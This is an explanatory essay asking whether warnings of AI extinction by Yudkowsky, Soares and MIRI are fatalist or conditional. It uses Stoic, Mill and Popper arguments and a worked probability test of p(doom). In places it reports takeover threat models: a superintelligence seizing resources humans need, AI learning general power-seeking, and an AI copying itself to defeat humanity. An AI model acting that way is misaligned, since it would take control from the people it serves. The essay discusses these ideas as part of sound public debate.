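# Are AI catastrophe arguments fatalist, or are they conditional warnings?

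## What are AI pessimists accused of?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Several companies are trying to build it. A small group of writers has warned for about two decades that whoever succeeds will very probably kill everyone on Earth, and in 2026 that warning reached a mass audience. Some critics call these writers fatalists, meaning that they believe doom will come whatever anyone does. The accusation is serious because a warning is useful only to people who can still do something about the danger.

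### Who the pessimists are

The best-known AI pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI more than twenty years ago, and Soares is its president. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky first tried to build an AI with general abilities, then came to think that such a system could be very hard to control and possibly deadly, and turned to making AI safe. MIRI writes in its description of itself that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

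MIRI (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that "can substantially surpass humans in all strategically relevant activities", and gives economic, scientific and military activities as examples. A program that passes every university exam but could not plan better than an army or produce more than an economy would not meet this definition.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that engineers grow a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to pursue goals that nobody chose, and to win any conflict with humanity over them. According to MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level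 AI Threats*, such a system, if it were good at reaching its goals, would take control of all the resources it could, including those that people need to survive, even if it did not hate people or want to dominate them.

Kraus finds this case unproven. He argues that nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a system with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, or how the world will have changed before anyone builds one. This is an objection to the truth of the argument, and it could succeed without showing that the argument is fatalist. Other critics question motives. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists the usual suspicions that AI companies issue such warnings to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from nearer harms, or to get regulators to shut out their smaller rivals.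 Alexander rejects all of these. Even if they were true, they wouldn't show that the warnings are fatalist, because a warning issued as marketing could still leave plenty of room for action.

### One number for many opinions

People in the field often sum up their view of the danger in a single figure, their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. *What is "p(doom)"?*, from AISafety.info, a site where specialists and volunteers answer questions about AI risk, explains the figure as a degree of personal belief. Someone who thinks a team has a 20% chance of winning a match might be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never met. A p(doom) of 20% is the same kind of judgment and requires no formal model or record of past cases. AISafety.info is explicit that the number is the chance that a catastrophe happens, not the chance that one is inevitable, although the word "doom"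 suggests something inescapable.

These figures became widely known in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios compared this with older estimates: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), cites Alexander's figures of between one in five and one in three.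 Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher. Kraus reports that he once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

These numbers are not estimates of the same event. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, whereas Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could happen with most people still alive. AISafety.info relays a complaint by the writer Isaac King that some people count dystopias as doom while others count only extinction, and that some leave out catastrophes that humans cause on purpose with AI's help. Verbal descriptions are no easier to compare. Lina Khan called herself an optimist when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, yet her estimate was about 15%.

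Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the concept of p(doom) badly misleading, because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. To take an invented example, suppose one person thinks that a superintelligence would kill everyone with 90% probability, and that governments have an even chance of preventing anyone from building it. A second person is sure that somebody will build it and thinks the chance of disaster after that is 45%. Both have a p(doom) of 45%, so the number doesn't show that the first person believes a political decision could remove the danger, while the second expects no such decision.

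### Three meanings of "doomer"

Critics usually call the pessimists "doomers", a label that is loose and often hostile. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three opinions that can earn a person the name:

1. Extinction caused by AI is plausible enough to pay attention to, and to make some sacrifices to prevent.
2. Extinction caused by AI is highly probable. We will probably fail to avoid it, but it is worth trying.
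3. Extinction caused by AI is inevitable, and not even worth trying to prevent.

The first opinion is fairly common among specialists. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. If that estimate makes someone a doomer, the word applies to much of the profession, including Amodei. AISafety.info cites Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI as examples of the second opinion.

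Only the third opinion is fatalism. AISafety.info says that people do talk this way about climate change, but that it is "uncommon for people to be fatalistic about AI risk in this way". The site offers no count to support this, and its contributors take the danger seriously themselves, so the remark is better treated as testimony from people who know the debate well than as a finding. Still, critics who call the pessimists fatalists have to show that the pessimists hold the third opinion. A very high estimate of the risk is not enough to show this, because people can think success is unlikely and still try, as a surgeon may operate on a patient who has one chance in fifty.

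Some people in the field want to drop the word "doomer". Rob Bensinger has suggested sorting people by how likely they think catastrophe is, from "fractionalists" under 2%, through "wary" and "alarmed", to "grim" above 80%, with a separate set of names for what they want done about building AI. Separating the two is sensible because people may agree on the odds and disagree about the remedy. According to AISafety.info, though, no replacement has caught on. The post *Some reasons to not say doomer* objects to the word for a different reason, which is that such a label turns an opinion into an identity, and people reason badly about questions that touch their identity.

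### Amodei's complaint

The clearest recent statement of the charge comes from Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, sets out the dangers he sees in AI and how he thinks people should talk about them. His first piece of advice is to "avoid doomerism", by which he partly means the belief that doom is inevitable. He calls this "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay sincere but also a very long piece of marketing, since Anthropic sells itself on safety.

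Calling the belief false means that the outcome is still open, and calling it self-fulfilling means that the belief can help bring about what it predicts. Amodei does not explain how, but he probably means that people who are convinced they are doomed stop working on the problem, and a disaster they could have prevented then happens. The second claim depends on the first, because giving up can affect the outcome only if the outcome is still open.

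He also uses "doomerism" more broadly, for "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He writes that when public worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action that the evidence did not justify. He thinks this caused a backlash that left the subject polarized and stuck. He considers prophecies of salvation through AI just as unhelpful. An essay from the Social Science Research Council also draws the religious comparison, placing "AI doomers" in a history of more than 200 public announcements that the world was about to end. But a religious tone is weak evidence of fatalism, because people who sound this way may still think that action can help.

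Amodei names nobody in this passage. Further on, he describes a more specific view that he says many doomers hold. On this view, developers train an AI on a great many tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The AI therefore learns to seek power in general, continues to do so in the real world, and eventually disempowers or destroys humanity. Amodei objects that people who hold this view mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. The argument assumes, for instance, that an AI pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that their models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He does accept the weaker claim that AI systems are capable, unpredictable and hard to control, and he thinks this is dangerous enough without any claim that disaster is certain.

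The word "inevitable" describes doom itself in the first passage, but in the second it describes what an AI will do once people have trained it in a certain way. A person can believe the second claim without believing the first, because people might decide not to train it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected to the passage and accused Amodei of posing as the sensible middle while attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. By September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly, and said that Anthropic's own warnings had got it accused of "doomerism". Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insisted that the size of the risk depends on what people do, and rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Nielsen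 makes nearly the same point about p(doom).

### Four accusations in one

Critics who call the pessimists fatalists may be making any of four accusations, and evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to the others.

**Critics accuse AI pessimists of claiming that doom is inevitable.** Neil Chilson makes this charge most plainly in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Reason. He writes that they believe AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and these machines will inevitably kill everyone". The charge needs both claims of inevitability, because if superintelligence would certainly kill everyone but people could still decline to build it, doom would be avoidable. MIRI's researchers make their own forecast conditional, writing that *if* researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present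 methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Readers can check this part of the charge against the texts.

**The authors have given up.** On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", and wrote that survival was "unattainable". Kraus opens his review with this episode. Chilson says that the book offers "stasis and despair", but he spends much of the same review attacking its authors for wanting a worldwide ban on AI research, and people in despair would be unlikely to campaign for one. This accusation is about the state of mind and conduct of particular people, and someone can lose heart over a danger that he still believes others could avert.

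**The message makes other people give up.** This is the "self-fulfilling" half of Amodei's phrase, and *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) makes a related complaint that "doomerism may be counterproductive". The accusation is about how audiences react, so the wording of the warnings cannot settle it. Readers might lose hope after a carefully hedged warning, or protest after a crude prophecy. Critics disagree about which reaction to fear. Chilson worries that frightened people will do too much, by giving governments and large firms control of the technology or, at worst, by turning to terrorism. The reaction Axios reported in September 2026 also looked more like alarm than resignation. Outsiders treated the numbers like a warning about an unsafe aircraft, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

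**The outlook repeats an older philosophy of technology as fate.** On this view, the pessimists are heirs of thinkers such as the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who many readers believe taught that technology follows its own course and people can only watch. The accusation depends on whether Ellul and Heidegger taught this and whether the pessimists resemble them. There is some reason to doubt the resemblance. AISafety.info notes that many "AI doomers" are optimistic about technological progress and make an exception for AI, and it is hard to see why anyone who thought all technology was fate would make exceptions. A person could, however, welcome technology in general and still think that nobody can stop AI, and Amodei says that AI can't be stopped in the same essay that warns against doomerism.

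## When is a prediction of catastrophe fatalist?

People who call doom inevitable may mean that nobody can stop it, or only that they don't expect anybody to. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how these claims differ, and their arguments supply a test. A prediction of catastrophe is fatalist if it implies that the chance of disaster would be the same whatever people did.

### The patient and the doctor

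The lazy argument, which English writers also call the idle argument, concludes that effort is pointless in a world governed by fate. The Roman statesman Cicero set it down in 44 BC in *de Fato*, or *On Fate*. It concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If fate has decided that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has decided that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
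3. Fate has decided one or the other.
4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

Critics used the argument against believers in fate, especially the Stoics, because it seemed to show that their belief would make all action futile. In the translation published by the Logic Museum, Cicero says that anyone who gave in to it would live "a life of absolute inaction". He adds that the argument works just as well without the word "fate". If it has been true from all eternity that you will recover, it seems that you will recover whatever you do.

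Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but still thought that sick people should call doctors. He answered the lazy argument by separating simple facts from complex ones. His example of a simple fact is that Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, whatever he does. Laius having a son, Oedipus, is a complex fact because it requires Laius to sleep with a woman. Similarly, nobody can say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia "whether he has an opponent or not", because wrestling takes two people. Chrysippus thought that recovery from an illness was complex too. You may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because the doctor treats you. In that case the first line of the lazy argument is false, because you would have died without the doctor.

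The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* says that this reply "seems exactly right" and works equally well against the version without the word "fate". It adds that it is hard to say exactly which step of that other version goes wrong, and that a belief in fate may still cause trouble for people deciding what to do, even though the lazy argument fails to show this. Some scholars think the lazy argument is a more serious problem for the Stoics. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds most of the objections that Alexander, an ancient follower of Aristotle, raised against the Stoics unconvincing, but defends his version of the lazy argument.

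Carneades, another ancient critic, thought the whole exchange careless and attacked the Stoics more directly. He argued that if earlier causes tie all events together, then nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus answered this kind of worry by comparing a person to a cylinder. Someone who pushes a cylinder starts it moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. Similarly, something outside a person may prompt a decision, but the person's own nature determines what the decision is. Cicero thought Chrysippus had tried to find a middle position between necessity and freedom but had ended up supporting necessity against his will.

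Carneades' objection applies to every human action, from calling a doctor to eating breakfast, so it gives no reason to single out people who predict disasters. Chrysippus' distinction is more useful. Extinction by superintelligence looks much more like the birth of Oedipus than like a simple fact such as the day of Socrates' death, because it cannot happen unless somebody builds a superintelligence first. Somebody who predicts it could still be treating it as a simple fact.

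### Fatalism, determinism and pessimism

Philosophers do not agree on what "fatalism" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, the word in everyday speech means an attitude of resignation towards events that people think inevitable, but philosophers usually mean the doctrine that nobody ever has the power to act differently from the way they do. Craig (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, mentions a further meaning, that human choices have no influence on the future, and calls it "barely coherent". A reply on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), objects that this is an argument against a claim nobody disputes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Causal Determinism* uses much the same definition that the blog post rejects, describing fatalism as the thesis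 that all events, or at least some, "are destined to occur no matter what we do".

This last definition fits the charge against AI pessimists best. If fatalism meant that nobody can ever act otherwise than they do, it would apply to everything people do and have no special connection with AI. Craig's doubt about coherence also matters less when the claim is about a single event. It is easy to believe that nobody can stop the next solar eclipse, even though it is hard to believe that human action never affects anything. An astronomer who forecasts the eclipse is correctly fatalist about it, so critics who show that a view is fatalist haven't yet shown that it is false.

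Determinism is the doctrine that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. It differs from fatalism because human decisions in a deterministic world are among the causes of later events, so different decisions would lead to different results. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position is deterministic, but it still wins or loses because of the moves it plays.

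In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* distinguished fatalism from the belief that causes produce all human actions. Mill held that belief. A fatalist, he wrote, shares it but also thinks of whatever is going to happen that "there is no use in struggling against it". Mill blamed the confusion between the two on the word "necessity", which people use both when an effect can be prevented and when it can't. A person without air will die whatever anyone does, while a person who has swallowed poison will die unless somebody gives an antidote or pumps the stomach. Mill thought human actions resembled the poisoning, because another motive can always counteract the one pushing a person towards an act. He also admitted that most people who shared his belief in causes were probably fatalists "in their feelings", and that nobody was a consistent fatalist.

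A prediction can also be true without the predicted event being inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on fatalism gives the example of someone who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National. The horse did win, so the prediction was right when the person made it, but that doesn't mean the other horses never had a chance. Likewise, if a prediction of human extinction turned out to be correct, it would not follow that people had been unable to prevent the disaster.

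Pessimism is an expectation that things will go badly, and it doesn't require any view about whether action could make them go better. In *Hopeful Pessimism*, the philosopher Mara van der Lugt (2025) defends pessimism about the climate on these grounds. She argues that the thing to avoid is "not pessimism but fatalism or self-serving resignation", and connects pessimism with a long tradition of political activism. According to New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*, her example is Greta Thunberg, who told an audience at Davos "I don't want your hope" and kept campaigning. First Things' review, *Hope Without God?*, accepts van der Lugt's starting point, though it argues that she misunderstands hope. It compares pessimists to card players who think they hold the worse hand and expect to lose, but who "do not always fold".

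Pessimists' conduct is an imperfect guide to what they believe. Van der Lugt wants people to strive while expecting nothing from their efforts except the knowledge that they have done their duty. Someone who followed this advice while believing that their efforts would have no effect would be an active fatalist. The political theorist Mathias Thaler describes writers who come close to this. They reject mainstream activism and believe it is already too late to avert the collapse of civilization, a position he calls "eco-miserabilism". Thaler defends them against the charge of fatalism because they keep a radical kind of hope. His defence succeeds if fatalism is a mood of defeat, but if it is the belief that nobody can change a particular outcome, these writers are fatalists about the collapse, whatever they still hope for.

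### A test in probabilities

Let D stand for doom, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. P(D) is the probability that someone assigns to D, and P(D given A) is the probability they assign to D if people take action A. A view is fatalist about doom if P(D given A) is the same for every action people could take.

Whether a view is fatalist doesn't depend on how high its P(D) is. Someone who puts the chance of doom at only 5%, but believes that nobody can do anything to change it, is a fatalist about doom.

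The probabilities used to judge whether a prediction is fatalist have to describe what an action would cause, not what it would reveal. People who call a doctor are more likely to die within the month than people who don't, because they are more likely to be ill, but that doesn't mean calling a doctor is dangerous. Likewise, if governments suddenly banned AI research, an onlooker might become more worried, because the ban would suggest that officials had seen something alarming. The onlooker could still believe that the ban had made everyone safer.

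An invented example shows how the test works. Let B stand for the event that somebody builds superintelligence soon. A pessimist thinks that B is 90% likely, that doom is 95% likely if B happens, and that it is 2% likely if B doesn't happen. The overall probability of doom combines the two cases:

P(D) = P(B) × P(D given B) + P(not B) × P(D given not B)

The pessimist's probability of doom is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.857. If a political campaign could reduce the chance that anybody builds superintelligence soon from 90% to 80%, the probability of doom would fall to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.764. That is a drop of a little over nine percentage points.

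A moderate agrees with the pessimist about everything except how dangerous superintelligence would be, and thinks doom is only 10% likely if somebody builds it. By the moderate's estimates, the same campaign reduces the probability of doom from 9.2% to 8.4%. A third person thinks doom is 95% likely whether or not anybody builds superintelligence soon, perhaps because some other kind of AI would be just as deadly. By this person's estimate, the campaign doesn't reduce the probability of doom at all.

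| View | P(D given B) | P(D given not B) | P(D) before the campaign | P(D) after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.857 | 0.764 | 0.093 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.092 | 0.084 | 0.008 |
| Expects doom either way | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |

The fall in P(D) always equals the change in P(B) multiplied by the gap between P(D given B) and P(D given not B). The pessimist's gap is 0.93 and the moderate's is 0.08, so the same campaign reduces the probability of disaster almost twelve times as much on the pessimist's estimates, which gives the pessimist much more reason to join it. The moderate also has more to lose from delay, because on the moderate's estimates superintelligence would arrive without disaster in nine cases out of ten and bring whatever benefits it offers.

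This conclusion assumes that the pessimist and the moderate expect the campaign to be equally effective, but a pessimist about AI may well be a pessimist about politics too. If the pessimist expected the campaign to reduce P(B) by less than about 0.009, while the moderate still expected a reduction of 0.1, the pessimist would expect it to do less good than the moderate would. So a very high estimate of the danger gives people a reason to act only if they also think that action has a reasonable chance of working. Doubling a tiny chance of survival looks negligible in percentage points, and Yudkowsky prefers to measure progress in log odds, a scale on which the same doubling is not negligible.

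Making superintelligence safer would also reduce the danger, by lowering P(D given B). If technical research could cut that figure from 95% to 90%, the pessimist's probability of doom would fall by 4.5 percentage points. Some pessimists may believe that no foreseeable research could do this and that only stopping development would help. They are fatalists about the research but not about doom, though a critic who hears them dismiss every technical proposal could easily conclude that they think doom is inevitable.

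Much also depends on which actions count as available. Some critics regard a worldwide ban on superintelligence as practically impossible. If they are right, a pessimist who thinks that only a ban would help has no workable proposal left. The pessimist's view still isn't fatalist, because the pessimist believes a ban is possible. The critics could object instead that this belief is politically naive.

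### How a warning becomes a forecast

"If you drink this, you will die" is a conditional warning, which a speaker normally gives to stop the listener from drinking. To turn it into the forecast "You will die", the speaker has to add that the listener is going to drink.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper separated conditional predictions, of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies, of the form "Y will take place". Most predictions in natural science are conditional. Scientists make unconditional predictions, such as the date of an eclipse, by combining conditional predictions with a statement that the conditions are fulfilled.

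Someone who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone can take the same step. They believe that if somebody builds it (the antecedent), everyone dies (the consequent). If they also become certain that somebody will build it, they are forecasting unconditionally that everyone will die. In the pessimist's figures, raising P(B) from 0.9 to 1 raises P(D) from 0.857 to 0.95.

Fatalism can enter a conditional argument through its antecedent, but certainty about the antecedent isn't always fatalist. Suppose two people both think superintelligence is about 91% likely soon and share the pessimist's view of what it would do, so both put the chance of doom at about 86%. The first thinks an enforced international ban would cut the chance of anybody building superintelligence to 10%, that without a ban the chance is 95%, and that governments are only 5% likely to impose one. On this view, a ban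 would reduce the probability of doom from about 90% to about 11%. The second thinks secret projects would keep the chance of superintelligence at 91% even with a ban, so a ban would achieve nothing. Their forecasts match, but only the second person is a fatalist about a ban, because the first thinks a ban would greatly reduce the risk but doubts that governments will impose one.

Mill pointed out that our close friends can often predict what we will do, and that we don't feel any less free for it. A doctor may be nearly sure that a patient will keep smoking, and equally sure that the patient would live longer by quitting. A doctor who tells the patient this is giving a warning, even while expecting the patient to ignore it.

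Popper's account also gives critics of AI pessimism a better objection than the charge of fatalism. He thought that people can make reliable long-term prophecies only about systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. Modern society is not that kind of system. He warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Anyone who is certain that somebody will build superintelligence is probably relying on trends that could change in this way, such as growing investment and improving models.

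Popper had a further argument, which bears on the consequent. He held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, because it would then already have that knowledge. How dangerous superintelligence would be depends partly on what people will have learned about controlling it by the time it arrives, so a firm prediction that it will kill everyone needs a limiting assumption, such as that its makers use something like present methods. The argument applies equally to optimists who are sure that somebody will find a solution in time. It counts more against certainty than against estimates of probability, since a person can put the chance of a discovery at 10% without knowing what the discovery will be. The encyclopedia cites a reply by the philosopher Richard Hudelson, who argued that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development are impossible to know.

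The wording of a prediction can mislead readers about whether it is fatalist. People often say "we are going to crash" to get the driver to brake, and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy recommends treating a future catastrophe as fixed in order to prevent it. Conversely, a writer can start every sentence with "if" and still believe that the condition is bound to come true. To tell whether a prediction is fatalist, a reader has to find out what the writer thinks would happen if people tried to prevent the condition.

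### Whose efforts count

"There is nothing we can do" may refer to one person, a small group of researchers, or everyone on Earth. Mill noticed a similar shift in meaning when he described people who despair of changing their own characters. Such a person thinks that "nothing can now prevent" him from acting as he does, or at least that "no effort of his own can hinder it". Mill treated these two thoughts as one because he was writing about one person's power over himself. But people acting together may be able to prevent a danger to the whole world even if no one person can.

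Someone may believe that governments acting together could easily prevent superintelligence, but that one citizen's letter to a senator will make no difference. This person is a fatalist about the letter but not about doom. The belief may be sensible. If a ban requires agreement between several great powers, one country's effort could fail completely even if a joint effort would succeed, and each country might hold back because it expects the others to do the same. The obstacle is then a lack of coordination, which people can sometimes overcome with a treaty.

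"No difference" is often an exaggeration even for an individual. Suppose that a million people joining a campaign would together reduce P(B) from 0.9 to 0.8. If they join one after another, their contributions must add up to 0.1, so each person reduces P(B) by one ten-millionth on average. Many may contribute nothing, as most voters do in an election that isn't close, but some must contribute something. On the pessimist's figures, the average contribution reduces the probability of doom by about 0.000000093. Multiplying that by the world's eight billion people gives roughly 740 lives saved in expectation, compared with 64 on the moderate's figures.

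Nobody can measure such small probabilities, and a person who joins early, before anyone knows whether others will follow, may contribute far more or far less than the average. People may also decline to join for reasons other than futility, such as what they would have to give up. But someone who says "I can't stop this" usually says little about whether it can be stopped. A critic who calls that person a fatalist about doom would need to show that the person also despairs of what governments, companies and large movements could do together.

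## Do the most pessimistic authors say that doom is inevitable?

The best-known case that superintelligence would end humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has a condition in its title. They chose the "if" deliberately, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), and their subtitle uses "Would Kill Us All" rather than "Will". Some readers still mistook the book for a prophecy, which is understandable given a few things Yudkowsky and Soares have written and said elsewhere.

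### The claim and its conditions

Kraus quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim in full. If any company or group in the world builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They state the outcome without hedging, but they limit the conditions under which it would follow. The claim applies to every possible builder, however careful. It doesn't cover the chatbots that existed when they wrote it, or a superintelligence whose makers understand far more about AI than anyone does today.

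Both limits are less strict than they seem. AI Frontiers describes a story in the book in which even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" defeats humanity, because it can copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without rest. A reader who accepts this should also fear AI well short of superintelligence.

It is also unclear whether the most pessimistic writers are talking only about present methods. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote a passage that calls a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". (To align an AI is to give it goals that fit with what people want.) Taken alone, this means that no kind of training could ever work. But the writers they quote say elsewhere that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current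 level of knowledge and skill". They would have no reason to write "current" if they thought the problem could never be solved, so "no matter how" probably refers to the kinds of training that companies use now.

The last part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about how to avoid the disaster. They point out that humanity got through the Cold War and stopped the depletion of the ozone layer. In both cases, people changed course when carrying on as they were could have led to catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a treaty that halts work towards superintelligence, and they urge readers to help bring this about. They call one chapter "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Reviewers at Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching programme at the University of Texas, found this part of the book too hopeful. They doubted that anyone could delay superintelligence everywhere until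 its makers had learned to align it.

### The argument with Zach Robinson

In the week the book came out, Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, criticised it in a series of posts on X. His organisation supports a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people who work on AI risk belong to it. Robinson also sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. He was grateful to Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety to a wide public, but thought they were wrong about "doom being inevitable". He wrote that presenting doom as a foregone conclusion does not help anyone solve the problem.

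Robinson cited 2022 estimates by AI researchers and forecasters with strong records, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4% to 3%. He added that a study had found no correlation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their long-term forecasts, and that most people wouldn't accept even a 0.3% chance of losing everyone they love. He objected to treating doom as certain, because that makes AI's possible benefits to health and prosperity irrelevant. He also thought that people who look only at extinction will overlook other dangers, such as mass surveillance and authoritarian seizures of power.

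Several people who knew the book were baffled by Robinson's post. One replied that the authors go out of their way about four times to deny that doom is inevitable, and could only suppose that Robinson hadn't read the book. Another pointed to the "if" in its title. A more careful respondent agreed that the authors deny it, but added that they do think doom is nearly inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current methods. Robinson and other moderates also reject that conditional claim. The respondent thought the moderates were mistaken, but could imagine writing a post like Robinson's from their point of view.

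The replies offered other explanations too. One person suspected Robinson of letting people who hadn't read the book think it said doom was certain, while keeping a milder claim to fall back on if challenged, but allowed that he might just have been careless with words. Another observed that readers who know Yudkowsky and Soares think both men put the chance of doom extremely high. This person thought it can be fair to respond to what authors believe rather than what they wrote, but not in this case. A third mentioned Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity", which seems to treat doom as certain, and considered the book a step away from that view.

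The exchange mixed up two disputes. Robinson and the authors disagree about the conditional, which is how likely everyone is to die if somebody builds superintelligence by present methods. They may also disagree about the forecast, which is how likely everyone is to die, all things considered. Robinson's word "inevitable" is about the forecast, and so are his figures, because they include futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. A 3% forecast is consistent with the authors' conditional if superintelligence has only about a 3% chance of arriving by 2100. For someone who thinks its arrival is 50% likely, a 3% forecast means that superintelligence would have at most a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived, which contradicts the authors' conditional.

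Robinson's point about lost benefits concerns the book's conditional claim. Even if superintelligence built now would certainly kill everyone, its benefits would be lost only if people built it while it was still deadly. One respondent argued that the choice is between ending scarcity now at a high risk of extinction and ending it later at a much lower one. That answer holds only if waiting would make superintelligence safer, and people who die before the benefits arrive would still miss them. Robinson misdescribed the book, but most of his criticism would stand if he had added "if anyone builds it".

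### What the authors expect

Robinson would have found better evidence in the authors' expectations. Wired reported that both expect to die from superintelligence. In the book they write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Kraus gives their reasons: companies are openly trying to build it and have strong profit motives, AI could take over AI research and speed it up, and no law of physics prevents it. If somebody will build it, and everyone dies if somebody does, it seems to follow that everyone will die.

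But the argument has a gap. The authors forecast that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, by whatever method, while their conditional covers only present methods and present understanding. If governments banned the technology for fifty years and scientists then learned to build it safely, the forecast would come true and nobody would have to die. Doom follows only if we add the premise that somebody will build superintelligence too early. Wired's report suggests that both authors believe this.

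The report doesn't show how strongly they expect superintelligence to kill them. Suppose they think that everyone is 98% likely to die if somebody builds superintelligence by present methods, and that AI would kill nobody otherwise. They would then think they were more likely than not to be killed if they put the chance of somebody building it above about 51%, because 98% of 51% is roughly one half. So they could expect superintelligence to kill them and still give humanity nearly even odds of stopping in time.

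Yudkowsky's remark to Kevin Roose was much bleaker. A 99.5% chance that AI will kill Roose leaves at most half a percent for every way out, including a treaty that keeps the AI from being built, a scientific breakthrough and luck. Even this isn't fatalism if Yudkowsky thinks that a strict treaty would greatly reduce the danger and that governments will almost certainly never agree on one. But the difference would be hard for a listener to notice, and it's understandable that critics who hear only the number mistake his view for fatalism.

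In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira interviewed Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, about Amodei's essay. Speaking for himself, Stewart called the talk of inevitability a misrepresentation: "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing". Conduct is an imperfect guide to belief, but Stewart also told Shapira what he thinks the odds are.

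### What a p(doom) leaves out

When Shapira asked Stewart for his p(doom), Stewart asked which one he meant. He put the overall chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone at 60% to 90%, and the chance of disaster if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques at over 90%. He said that "most of my optimism comes from maybe we won't do that". When Shapira pressed him for a single number, he said 75%.

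The two estimates together give more information than the single number does. If the risk is 95% when somebody builds superintelligence by current techniques and, for simplicity, zero otherwise, then an overall risk of 60% means that Stewart thinks somebody is about 63% likely to build it, and an overall risk of 90% means about 95%. So his range of 60% to 90% is mostly uncertainty about what people will decide to do. A listener who hears only "75%" could easily take it for uncertainty about the machine. When Shapira asked for one number, he also asked about a slightly different event. He wanted the chance that, within a couple of decades, the future will hold less value than the past did, rather than the chance that everyone will be dead.

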